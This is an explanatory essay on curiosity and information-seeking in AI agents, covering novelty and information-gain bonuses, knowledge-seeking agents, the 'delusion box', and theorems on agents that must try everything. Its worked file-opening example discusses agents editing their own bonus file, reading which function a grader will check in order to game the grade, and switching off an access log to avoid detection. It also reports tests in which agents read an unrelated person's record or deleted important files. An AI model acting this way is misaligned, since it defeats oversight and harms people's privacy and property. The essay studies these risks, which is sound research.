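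This bonus rewards screens unlike those the agent has seen. It does not directly depend on how the world works, so an agent gets nothing for learning what a lever does if the resulting screen looks familiar. A television showing static would still earn the agent a bonus at first, but the predictor could in principle learn the target's response to static, because the target always gives the same output for the same image. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Even without any reward for points, its agents found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

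The agents also developed a habit that the researchers called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the predictor remained bad at predicting them. If so, a novelty bonus can draw an agent toward danger even if its formula has no term for danger.

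A *learning-progress* bonus pays for improvement in the agent's predictions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, along with the simpler bonus for error. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes it the basis of a plan for building agents, with a formula that amounts to

iₜ = L(θ_before; D) − L(θ_after; D)

L is the model's total surprise over a stretch of observations D, calculated once with the weights from before an update and once with the weights from after it. The bonus is the drop in L. Suppose the old model gave each of three observations a probability of ¼, for a total surprise of 6 bits, and the new one gives each a probability of ½, for a total of 3 bits. The bonus is then 3. For three tosses of a coin already known to be fair, the total is 3 bits both times, so the bonus is 0. Csaky tests both sets of weights on observations that came after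 the update, so an agent can't earn much by memorising a burst of static.

The agent doesn't earn this bonus for what it has already mastered or for what is still too hard for it, so a beginner would earn nothing from an important theorem far beyond its grasp. Csaky argues that if poor sensors, weak actuators or too little memory limit an agent's progress, the agent has reason to improve them, provided the drawbacks aren't too great. A built-in drive to learn can therefore give rise to instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. According to Burda and colleagues, measures of improvement tend to take a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale.

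### An agent that seeks only knowledge

*Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the probability that the agent gave to a hypothesis ν before it observed e, and w(ν | e) is the probability afterwards, the gain is

IG(e) = Σ_ν w(ν | e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

Suppose an agent finds a lever next to a lamp and has two equally likely hypotheses. If the lever is connected, pulling it lights the lamp 90% of the time. If it is reversed, pulling it lights the lamp 10% of the time. The agent pulls the lever and the lamp lights. The probability that the lever is connected rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Next to the lever is a coin that the agent already knows to be fair. Here are the averages that it should expect from each action:

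| | First pull of the lever | Second pull, after the lamp lit | Any toss of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

The first pull of the lever and the toss of the coin are equally surprising. After one pull, an agent that seeks surprise prefers the coin and will keep tossing it indefinitely. An agent that seeks information prefers the lever, because it can learn nothing from the coin.

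Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards and aims only to explore its world completely. The agent looks for improbable observations. This works in a world without chance, where an observation can be improbable only because the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. Where chance plays a role, the agent can mistake noise for knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with KL-KSA, the "Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent", named after the divergence in the formula above.

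KL-KSA starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then follows the plan π with the highest expected information gain over its whole lifetime. In a simplified form of the definition given by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the value of a plan is

V(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

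Here e is a sequence of observations that the plan might produce, ν(e) is its probability under one hypothesis, and ξ(e) is the average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses, weighted by w. Under this formula, a plan has value only if the hypotheses disagree about what it will lead to, so noise doesn't attract the agent. If every hypothesis assigns the same probability to a sequence of coin tosses, the average is that probability too, so each fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

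The agent can still explore random processes. If it doesn't know whether a coin is fair, its hypotheses make different predictions, and it will toss the coin until it would learn too little from further tosses. How long that takes, and whether the agent recognises noise at all, depend on its hypotheses.

The full KL-KSA considers every computable world, including those governed by chance, and gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can describe. No computer could run it exactly, but Leike and Hutter proved that an ordinary program can approach a nearly optimal version of it, given unlimited time. Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape.

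Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran small approximations of these agents in grid mazes. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In one version, the agents were uncertain only about where the dispenser was. Once they found it, the agents that sought improbable observations stayed next to it, because its next payout was the only thing they still couldn't predict. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. In a second version, the agents didn't know the layout of the maze either. KL-KSA found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored the reward, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

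Aslanides and colleagues define information gain as the fall in the agent's uncertainty, whereas *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of several kinds of built-in motivation, uses the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. The two measures have the same expected value but can differ for a single observation. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the lever is connected, but then the lamp stays dark and the agent's confidence drops to 50%. It gains 0.74 bits as measured by the divergence but loses 0.53 bits by the other measure, because it is less certain than before. A designer who gives a bonus for information gain after each observation therefore has to decide whether discovering a mistake should earn one.

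### Can an agent fake knowledge?

In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent change its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) formalizes the idea. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a rule d for changing its observations. The environment produces an observation oₑ, but the agent receives d(oₑ). If d replaces every observation with one that includes the highest possible reward, the agent receives that reward whatever happens in the environment.

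Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks reward will use the box. Suppose the maximum reward is 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without the box. The agent therefore chooses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, being about 83% sure that the box exists is enough, and exploring can make the agent that sure. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a particular goal or correct predictions will also use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

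The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which they argue won't consistently use the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that rewards are easy to fake, but an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thinks seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

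The argument is sound for the box itself. An agent that knows the rule d can't learn more from d(oₑ) than from oₑ, because it could apply d to oₑ on its own. If the box always shows the lamp as lit, the first pull of the lever is worth 0 bits instead of 0.53. KL-KSA might still try the box once or twice to learn how it works.

But Orseau's reason is too broad as stated, because an agent that rolls dice doesn't know in advance what it will introduce. The agent with the television remote control produced its own randomness in this way and earned a bonus for surprise without making any progress. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent could stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion. His argument therefore works only with the 2013 definition of knowledge, under which dice are worth nothing once the agent knows their odds.

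It also needs an ideal reasoner like KL-KSA, which immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows and never forgets. A real agent could scramble a file, delete the key and spend a week recovering it, and a bonus for learning progress might reward it for the whole week. Measuring the fall in uncertainty would help if the measurement registered the forgetting, because deleting the key would then count as a loss equal to the later gain. Ring and Orseau also studied agents whose environment can rewrite their memories, and Orseau says such agents would generally find the rewriting hard to notice.

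A third difficulty is that the mathematics puts the agent's calculations outside the world it acts on. Orseau and Ring criticise this assumption themselves, since any real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world. A curiosity bonus is then a number in the computer's memory, and anything that can write to that memory can change it. An agent that wanted the bonus itself would gain a lot by changing the number, even though doing so would give it no useful knowledge.

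An agent can gain real knowledge by causing harm. For example, an agent that has learned all it can from a quiet town could learn more by setting fire to it.

### Curiosity in language models

Some researchers now use curiosity bonuses in post-training, when developers turn a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses two examples. The first, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, bases its bonus on the *perplexity* of the model's response, which measures how improbable the model finds the text. A response has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave each piece of it a probability of ½, and 4 if it gave each piece a probability of ¼. The second, CoVo, combines a bonus of this kind with a reward based on how consistent the model's lines of reasoning are. Such bonuses can stop a model from settling too early on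 one way of solving problems. But they measure how unusual the model's own output is, so a model could earn them without learning anything about the world.

Curiosity can also come from character training, in which developers describe the personality they want and train the model towards responses that fit the description. If the description includes curiosity, the model may learn to ask follow-up questions and express interest in the answers. Developers don't need a formula for novelty or information gain to do this. A model trained this way may or may not also look for answers when nobody is there to read its questions.

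Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents don't explore curiously. When a model is in use, its weights are fixed, and so is the function that turns the text in front of it into probabilities for the next piece of text. Developers can make its choices more random, generate many answers and keep the best, search through a tree of partial answers, or supply documents. In the paper's terms, these methods change how the model samples or what it reads, without improving a model of the world that it is exploring. The paper reserves the word "curious" for systems that meet these conditions:

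1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, which is different from predicting its own output.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects their results to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
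5. In open-ended work, it chooses for itself what to investigate.

The first four are enough for curiosity about a subject that someone else has chosen. For example, an agent studying a new material is curious in the paper's sense if it works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart, revises them, and uses them to choose the next experiment. An agent is not curious in this sense if it just thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order, and records the failures.

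A few existing systems come close to meeting these conditions. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain English about how its environment behaves, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions using a bonus based on how well those hypotheses predict what happens. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting the first four conditions. They think Voyager, which builds up a library of skills as it acts, has memory but lacks predictions that it acts to improve. AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to maximise a score, does not meet the fifth condition because people choose the score.

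Amayuelas and colleagues answer several objections. One is that models do learn from their context, since their predictions improve as results accumulate. They grant that this can meet the first two conditions, within limits, but reply that the agent doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it has learned when the text drops out of the context window. To the objection that agents with tools already interact with their environments, they reply that interaction is necessary but not enough, and they cite a study in which agents discovered information but failed to act on it. To the objection that reinforcement learning does change the weights, they reply that it usually does so between tasks, too late to guide an investigation already under way. They mention research on models that keep learning during use as a way to narrow this gap.

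The paper is persuasive about bonuses for unusual text, but its broader conclusion depends more on definitions. It claims that neither failure of learning from context "can be closed by prompting or sampling differently", yet WorldLLM meets the conditions without any change to its weights. A developer could likewise instruct an agent to write down its hypotheses, run the most informative test and save the results to a file. The fourth condition is also an odd requirement for curiosity, because a person with severe amnesia can be curious about a noise in the next room. For systems whose workings are hidden inside a network, the paper makes only the weaker claim that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, rather than that it is absent.

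They propose behavioural tests for such cases. For the third condition, the experimenter offers the agent actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative ones, and whether that preference disappears when the internal signal that rewards learning is disabled. The test deliberately excludes instrumental information-seeking, so an agent that reads a server's log because it needs the password inside would fail it. Even if Amayuelas and colleagues are right that most current agents lack curiosity, those agents might still look where they shouldn't for information that helps with their tasks.

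### What a bonus leaves behind

KL-KSA chooses each action by calculating the information it expects to gain, so its goal is the one its formula specifies. In the 2018 studies, the bonus instead changed the weights of a network that turns pictures into button presses, and nothing in that process guarantees that the finished network represents novelty or information at all. The proofs about KL-KSA therefore don't apply to a network trained with a bonus for information gain.

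Training an agent with a bonus for discoveries could leave it with a desire for reward, rather than a desire to know or a mere habit. The agent would then seek discoveries because it has learned that they bring the bonus. Its curiosity would be built-in, but its motive would be instrumental, like that of a detective who works for the fee.

Curiosity bonuses fade, which is one reason to expect more than a narrow habit. Opening the same kind of door stops earning a bonus once the model can predict what is behind it, so training keeps favouring policies that move on to something else. On the other hand, the dance with the skulls looks like a habit, and so does some of what the Mario agents learned. Burda and colleagues trained agents for curiosity on the first level and then moved them to others. With features from a random network, the training helped on a level with similar colours but not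 on one set at night. This result fits an agent whose habits depended on the look of the screen, but it also fits one that had the goal of seeing new things and could no longer recognise a ledge in the dark.

An agent can desire reward only if it represents reward as something it can get. An agent that sees only the screen of a Mario game has little opportunity to form that idea. A language model has much more if it has read about reinforcement learning and can find the grading code on the computer it is using. A model trained to have a curious character may likewise ask questions because it wants the answers, because it has picked up a manner of speaking, or because it expects whoever is grading it to approve.

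We can't distinguish these possibilities by scores or rooms visited, since all three agents would visit many rooms during training. Their behavior would differ if they found a way to change the bonus directly. For example, an agent might be trained to explore a warehouse, with its bonus stored in a file it can edit. If it only has a habit of exploring, it keeps walking the aisles. If it wants to know about the warehouse, it might open the file out of interest, but it gains nothing by raising the bonus. If it wants the reward, it raises the bonus and has no further use for the warehouse, unless it needs to find out who might change the bonus back. Orseau's argument that knowledge can't be faked applies to the agent that wants knowledge but gives no protection against the one that wants the reward.

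## The same choice under each motive

In an invented example comparing the two motives, an agent has to repair a program for a grade and could open three private files.

A working program earns 1 point. As with the pump, fault A has probability 0.6, fault B has probability 0.4, and the agent has time to repair only one. The grader will also check one of two other functions, chosen with equal probability, and give 0.6 points if the agent has tidied that one. The agent has time to tidy only one.

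- **File 1** is an error log that shows which fault the program has. Like the perfect test of the pump, it is worth 0.4. It carries 0.97 bits of information, just under 1 because the odds are slightly uneven.
- **File 2** is a memo that says which of 32 equally likely employees will get a promotion. It is worth nothing to the task but carries 5 bits.
- **File 3** shows which function the grader will check. It raises the expected score for tidying from 0.3 to 0.6, so it is worth 0.3, and it carries 1 bit.

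The agent assigns a penalty of 0.2 to opening any file, of which 0.02 is for the effort and 0.18 is the weight it puts on the harm to someone's privacy.

The table compares three agents. The instrumental agent wants only the grade. The curious agent wants only a bonus of 0.05 per bit. The third wants both, as in *VIME* (2016), a training method that adds weighted information gain to the task reward. The last three columns show what each agent gains or loses by opening each file, after subtracting 0.2 for opening it.

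| | Task value | Bonus | Instrumental agent | Curious agent | Agent with both motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| File 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| File 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The instrumental agent opens files 1 and 3, the curious agent opens only file 2, and the agent with both motives opens all three. The curious agent's choice depends heavily on the weight it gives each bit of information. It opens nothing if the weight is below 0.04 and everything if it is above about 0.21. A designer picks that weight, whereas file 1's instrumental value of 0.4 follows from the odds and the stakes.

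An agent with both motives can also open a file that it would leave closed with either motive alone. Suppose a fourth file has a task value of 0.12 and contains 2 bits of information, which add a curiosity bonus of 0.10. Each figure is below the 0.2 cost of opening the file, but their sum is 0.22, so the agent opens it.

### What each agent looks for

For an instrumental agent, the value of information depends on which bits it gets. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, describe bits as "means to maximizing reward and not ends", so an agent has to weigh the costs and benefits of particular ones. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that must pay to see their rewards. In one environment, the agent should ideally pay to learn about only two of the states, because it will pass through all the others whatever it does.

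File 3 is the most worrying of the three for safety. It carries a fifth as much information as the memo, but the instrumental agent wants it because the grader's plans affect the grade. After reading it, the agent will tidy the function the grader will check and neglect the other. An agent that wanted both functions to work equally well, and didn't care about the grade, would gain nothing from file 3. The curious agent also leaves the file alone, but only because 1 bit is too little to justify opening it. If the file described the whole grading system and carried 5 bits, the curious agent would open it as readily as the memo.

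Neither motive gives an agent a special reason to find out whether it has the wrong goal. If another file explained what the program's owner really wanted, but that information didn't affect the grade, the instrumental agent would have no use for it. The curious agent might read the file, but would have no reason to act on what it learned.

### When the search ends

If the owner is willing to say which fault the program has, the instrumental agent can ask. Suppose asking takes an effort of 0.02 and harms nobody. The agent then gains 0.38 instead of 0.20, and file 1, the harmful source, becomes worthless to it because the owner's answer provides the same information.

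Giving the curious agent a public encyclopedia doesn't work as well. If it has time for only one document, it will choose a public one with 5 bits of information instead of the private memo, because the public one takes less effort. But if it has time for both, it will read both, because the encyclopedia doesn't reveal who is getting the promotion.

Curiosity of this kind runs out if there is only so much to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq that usually acts to maximise expected reward, but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition" planned to teach it as much as possible. The chance of this is proportional to the information Inq expects to gain from the expedition, up to a cap. They prove that Inq's probability of exploring falls towards zero, because it begins with a finite amount of uncertainty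 about which environment it is in. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a class of bonuses based on information gain. They warn that a bonus that never fades may stop the trained agent from doing its task in the best way.

In the example, the three files contain 6.97 bits in total, so the curious agent can never earn more than about 0.35 in reward from them. That limit is much less reassuring in an office where people write new memos every day, because each new memo can add to the reward available.

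An instrumental agent can also stop gathering information too early. If it is wrongly convinced that opening any unfamiliar file will ruin its work, it won't open one and so won't discover its mistake. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of idealised learning agents, describes a theorem showing that a reward-seeking agent may start out giving some probability to every hypothesis and still never overcome a bias in its initial beliefs, because the bias keeps it from exploring. Such a mistake might help protect private files, but it could also keep the agent from reading a safety manual.

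### Costs and prohibitions

Both motives respond to costs. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested how cost affects curiosity in people. Participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for the result, they could watch either cards that gradually revealed it or cards that revealed nothing. Knowing early couldn't change the result. The informative cards were free on some trials, and on others they reduced any winnings by 1, 3 or 5 cents. In the first experiment, participants chose the informative cards on about 44% of trials overall. They chose them less often as the price rose, but some were still curious enough to pay 5 cents for information they couldn't use.

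The costs the agent counts matter more. Suppose the folder also contains 20 customers' records, each with an independent 10% chance of explaining a minor bug worth 0.3 points. Each record is then worth 0.03 to the task and, at 0.47 bits, earns a bonus of about 0.023. At the full cost of 0.2 per record, neither the instrumental nor the curious agent opens any of them. If the agents ignore privacy, the cost falls to 0.02 and both open all 20. The total number of files opened rises from 2 to 22 for the instrumental agent and from 1 to 23 for the curious agent.

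An instrumental agent that ignores the burden it puts on other people can therefore look very curious. In the example, it leaves the promotion memo alone only because it is certain that the memo is irrelevant, and real agents are seldom certain of that. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which inspecting information costs nothing and so, by Good's theorem, buyers want to inspect more and more of it.

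When a safe source is just as informative as a dangerous one, a very small difference in expected reward can determine which one an agent uses. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao et al., 2024) describes a maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per step and another loses $1,000 per step. A third arm holds a harmless cue that shows which is which. With two steps available, an agent can read the cue and then collect $1,000, or it can try one of the other arms first and end with either $2,000 or nothing. Both plans have the same expected reward and reveal the same information, so an agent that seeks reward and information has no reason to prefer the cue. Raising the loss to $1,001 is enough to make it read the cue. Da Costa and colleagues consider such adjustments impractical in complex environments and prefer to build risk aversion into the agent's objective.

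The paper also compares this agent with one that seeks only reward, which chooses its first move at random because it compares first moves only by their immediate reward. A reward-seeking agent that planned both moves would have reason to find out which arm gives the reward, even without a bonus for information.

Suppose the owner in the example forbids the agent to open any of the files. If the agent cares about the rule only because it might be punished, a 30% chance of being caught and losing 1 raises the cost of opening each file from 0.2 to 0.5. All three agents then leave the first three files closed, but they now have a reason to avoid detection. If the instrumental agent could switch off the access log, it would gain 0.3 by opening files 1 and 3. The curious agent would gain only 0.05, from the memo. An agent that treats the rule as binding excludes opening the files from its options,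 so neither motive can outweigh the rule.

### Stakes and unexplored territory

If the grade becomes ten times as important, file 1 is worth 4 to the instrumental agent and file 3 is worth 3. Each customer record is worth 0.3, so the agent now opens all 20, even though it gives privacy the same weight as before. The curious agent, whose bonus hasn't changed, still opens only the memo.

The same punishment no longer deters the instrumental agent from opening files 1 and 3. Even a punishment ten times as severe wouldn't stop it from opening file 1, which is worth 4. The total disincentive would be 3.2, because the punishment would have grown with the stakes but the agent's concern for privacy wouldn't have.

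The stakes also depend on how often the agent can use what it learns. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, how much the agent asks depends partly on how many more times it will do the task. Opening an error log may not be worthwhile for one repair, but it may well be if the agent expects to make a hundred similar repairs.

If there were a million more memos like file 2, all certain to be irrelevant, the instrumental agent would still open none of them, while the curious agent would open every one for a net gain of only 0.05 each. If each memo instead had some chance of helping with the repair, the instrumental agent might open some too, but it would stop once it had what it needed.

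### Where the model is too simple

The example gives every file a known cost, but a real agent often has to guess. Suppose a file has a 10% chance of being off limits, and opening it costs 2 if it is and nothing if it isn't. The expected cost is still 0.2. If the agent can check permissions first, its average gain from file 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.36, because it opens the file only when doing so is harmless. Even a curious agent has a reason to check, as long as it cares about the harm.

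The agent may not be able to see the permissions, though. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to share all the files in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files contains pay guidance that only managers and personnel staff may see, but its title doesn't show this, and the agent shares all three. In another case, an agent reads a confidential report and a document that partners may see, then sends a partner a summary of both. Reading each file looks safe, so adding up a penalty for each one would miss the harm of combining them.

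The task values are also upper limits because they assume a perfectly rational agent, as does the definition in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). An agent that misreads the error log will gain less than 0.4.

Some agents may not be weighing anything. In a test described in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had to check the status of one customer's loan application. It did so, but its search also reached an unrelated applicant's record and revealed that his immigration status was unclear. The record was irrelevant to the task, and nothing suggests that the model was curious about him. A habit of searching broadly would explain the result just as well. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with actions. An agent asked to clean up a folder deletes two junk files and also the only copy of some important passwords. The paper warns that stating the limits in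 the instructions spoils the test, because the agent can then follow the text without working out the limits itself.

Motives are hard to separate even in people. In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, participants wanted information more when they expected it to be useful, when they expected to feel better for knowing it, and when it concerned things they often thought about. The three estimated effects were similar in size.

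Tests of AI models can mix the motives too. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 leading language models on curiosity, defined as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. The models generally scored lower on curiosity than on favouring AI over humans or on flattering users. The curiosity score averages two tests, which measure how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous and how often it chooses to explore unknown content even when doing so is less safe. But an agent that asked the owner which fault the program had, instead of opening the log, would score higher on the first test and so look more dangerous. The second test is closer to the hazard, but a model could choose to explore because it wanted to know or because it expected the content to be useful.

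In some tasks, the two motives lead to the same behaviour. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence. Each further correct symbol adds to the agent's reward and never reduces its total bonus. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, adding a bonus of any size leaves the best policies unchanged, although it may affect how the agent learns. Watching an agent that had mastered this task therefore wouldn't reveal whether it also wanted the bonus.

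## When exploration does irreversible damage

In the file example, each agent could keep working whichever file it opened, but physical exploration can disable an agent permanently. A robot that drives off a quay to measure the harbour's depth may succeed, but it will not be able to explore anything else. The harbour floor is a *trap*, a state from which an agent cannot recover its earlier options.

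An agent can fall into a trap without any motive to seek information. Suppose an ε-greedy robot always works at the edge of a quay, and one of its four possible moves takes it into the water. With ε at 0.05, it makes that move by chance with probability 0.05 × ¼ = 0.0125 at each step, so the chance that it hasn't fallen in after 100 steps is about 28%.

Safety researchers already knew about this problem by 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned that learning programs might fly helicopters into the ground or cause serious trouble in industrial plants. The paper asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer, but random exploration doesn't use any. The paper also warned that systematic exploration could do more harm than random moves, because an agent might follow a bad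 plan consistently for a long time. Engineers often programmed a helicopter with a fixed reflex, such as climbing whenever it got too near the ground, but this works only if they can foresee everything that might go wrong.

### Why theorists assume that mistakes can be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

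Theorists often judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. They usually count learning as successful if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Suppose one of two actions leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0 and has no exit. An agent that doesn't know which is which takes the first action with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T if that action leads to Heaven and pT if it leads to Hell. One of these is at least T/2 whatever p is, so no agent can guarantee success. If Hell had an exit, an agent that landed there could easily meet the standard, because it would lose one point, switch to Heaven, and lose nothing more.

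Most theorists therefore assume that the agent can always escape from a bad state. Some let the agent return to the start at intervals. Others assume *ergodicity*, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no action would do any better there.

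These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) finds the same assumption behind "optimism under uncertainty", the common rule that an agent should assume untried actions are good until it learns otherwise. This rule works if later gains can offset early mistakes.

It is hard to prove that an exploring agent will have low regret without assuming that it can recover from its mistakes. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that draws one hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. They proved that this agent comes to act almost optimally, on average, in a very wide range of environments, including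 ones with traps. But to prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, they had to assume that it could recover from its mistakes, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop ergodicity and ask what happens to agents that meet a more forgiving standard. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, with probability 1,

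V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy from h onward, and V\*(h) is the value of the best possible policy from h onward. Both are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward at every future step gives a value of 1. *Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Both standards compare the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent in a trap is acting optimally if no policy could do better from inside it.

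The theorem also requires the *No Heaven assumption*, that the agent's value in its true environment never approaches 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step for as far ahead as it cares about.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, reach a point where E has happened or become inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

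The proof depends on the "try everything" lemma. Suppose an agent keeps coming across a red button, presses it three times with no good result, and never presses it again. Now imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A computer could simulate this world too, so the agent must also be asymptotically optimal there. But the agent never presses the button a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds. By the No Heaven assumption, its value in the real world stays short of 1, and so does its value in the second world. In the second world, however, the agent could raise its value to 1 with a single press whenever it came across the button. The gap between its value and the optimal value therefore never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

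The same argument rules out stopping after a million presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this step by step to longer plans. From any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often.

To prove the theorem, suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent will keep carrying out this plan, and its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can survive indefinitely only if such situations stop occurring, in which case its destruction has become inaccessible.

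Cohen and colleagues call this incapacity because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it had no way of destroying itself. They note that mental hospitals know a patient can do so with a pen. They accept that a chess program is not incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. "Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the mathematics justifies, since dangerous situations might stop recurring for harmless reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and deliberately leave destruction undefined. If it meant that all future rewards were zero, for example, an agent that had copied itself to another machine might count as destroyed while the copy kept running.

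One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump, and to keep jumping if it survived.

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so an agent might run for a century before the attempt that destroys it. The proof also relies on very strange worlds, in which the next leap brings eternal bliss. If a designer could rule out all such worlds in advance, the argument would no longer apply, but the agent's guarantee would no longer cover every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues want that generality because they are interested in advanced agents in the real world, which can't be reduced to a short list of fully visible states.

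A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers events that the agent has the opportunity to cause in a positive share of its time steps. The two theorems apply to Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues studied, to Inq, which goes on expeditions to learn, and to BayesExp, which is similar to Inq. All three agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

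### An agent that stops exploring

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter, gives some probability to every computable world and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues use a simpler agent of the same kind to explain how AIXI differs from asymptotically optimal agents.

This agent has two actions. The old one always gives a reward of ½. The new one either always gives 0, which has probability ½, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The probability of each i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), so the new action gives 1 from step 0 with probability ¼, from step 1 with probability 1/12, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

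If the agent always takes the old action, its value is 0.5. If it tries the new action at step 0 and returns to the old one for good if that fails, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875

The agent therefore has reason to explore, even though a failed attempt loses it half a point.

Now suppose the agent tries the new action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the new action would have started paying by then, and the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

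102/103 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, even though the calculation favors exploration by assuming that if the new action ever gives a reward, it gives the maximum reward immediately. The agent therefore stops exploring. By the same calculation, a single failure at step 9 or later is enough to make it stop.

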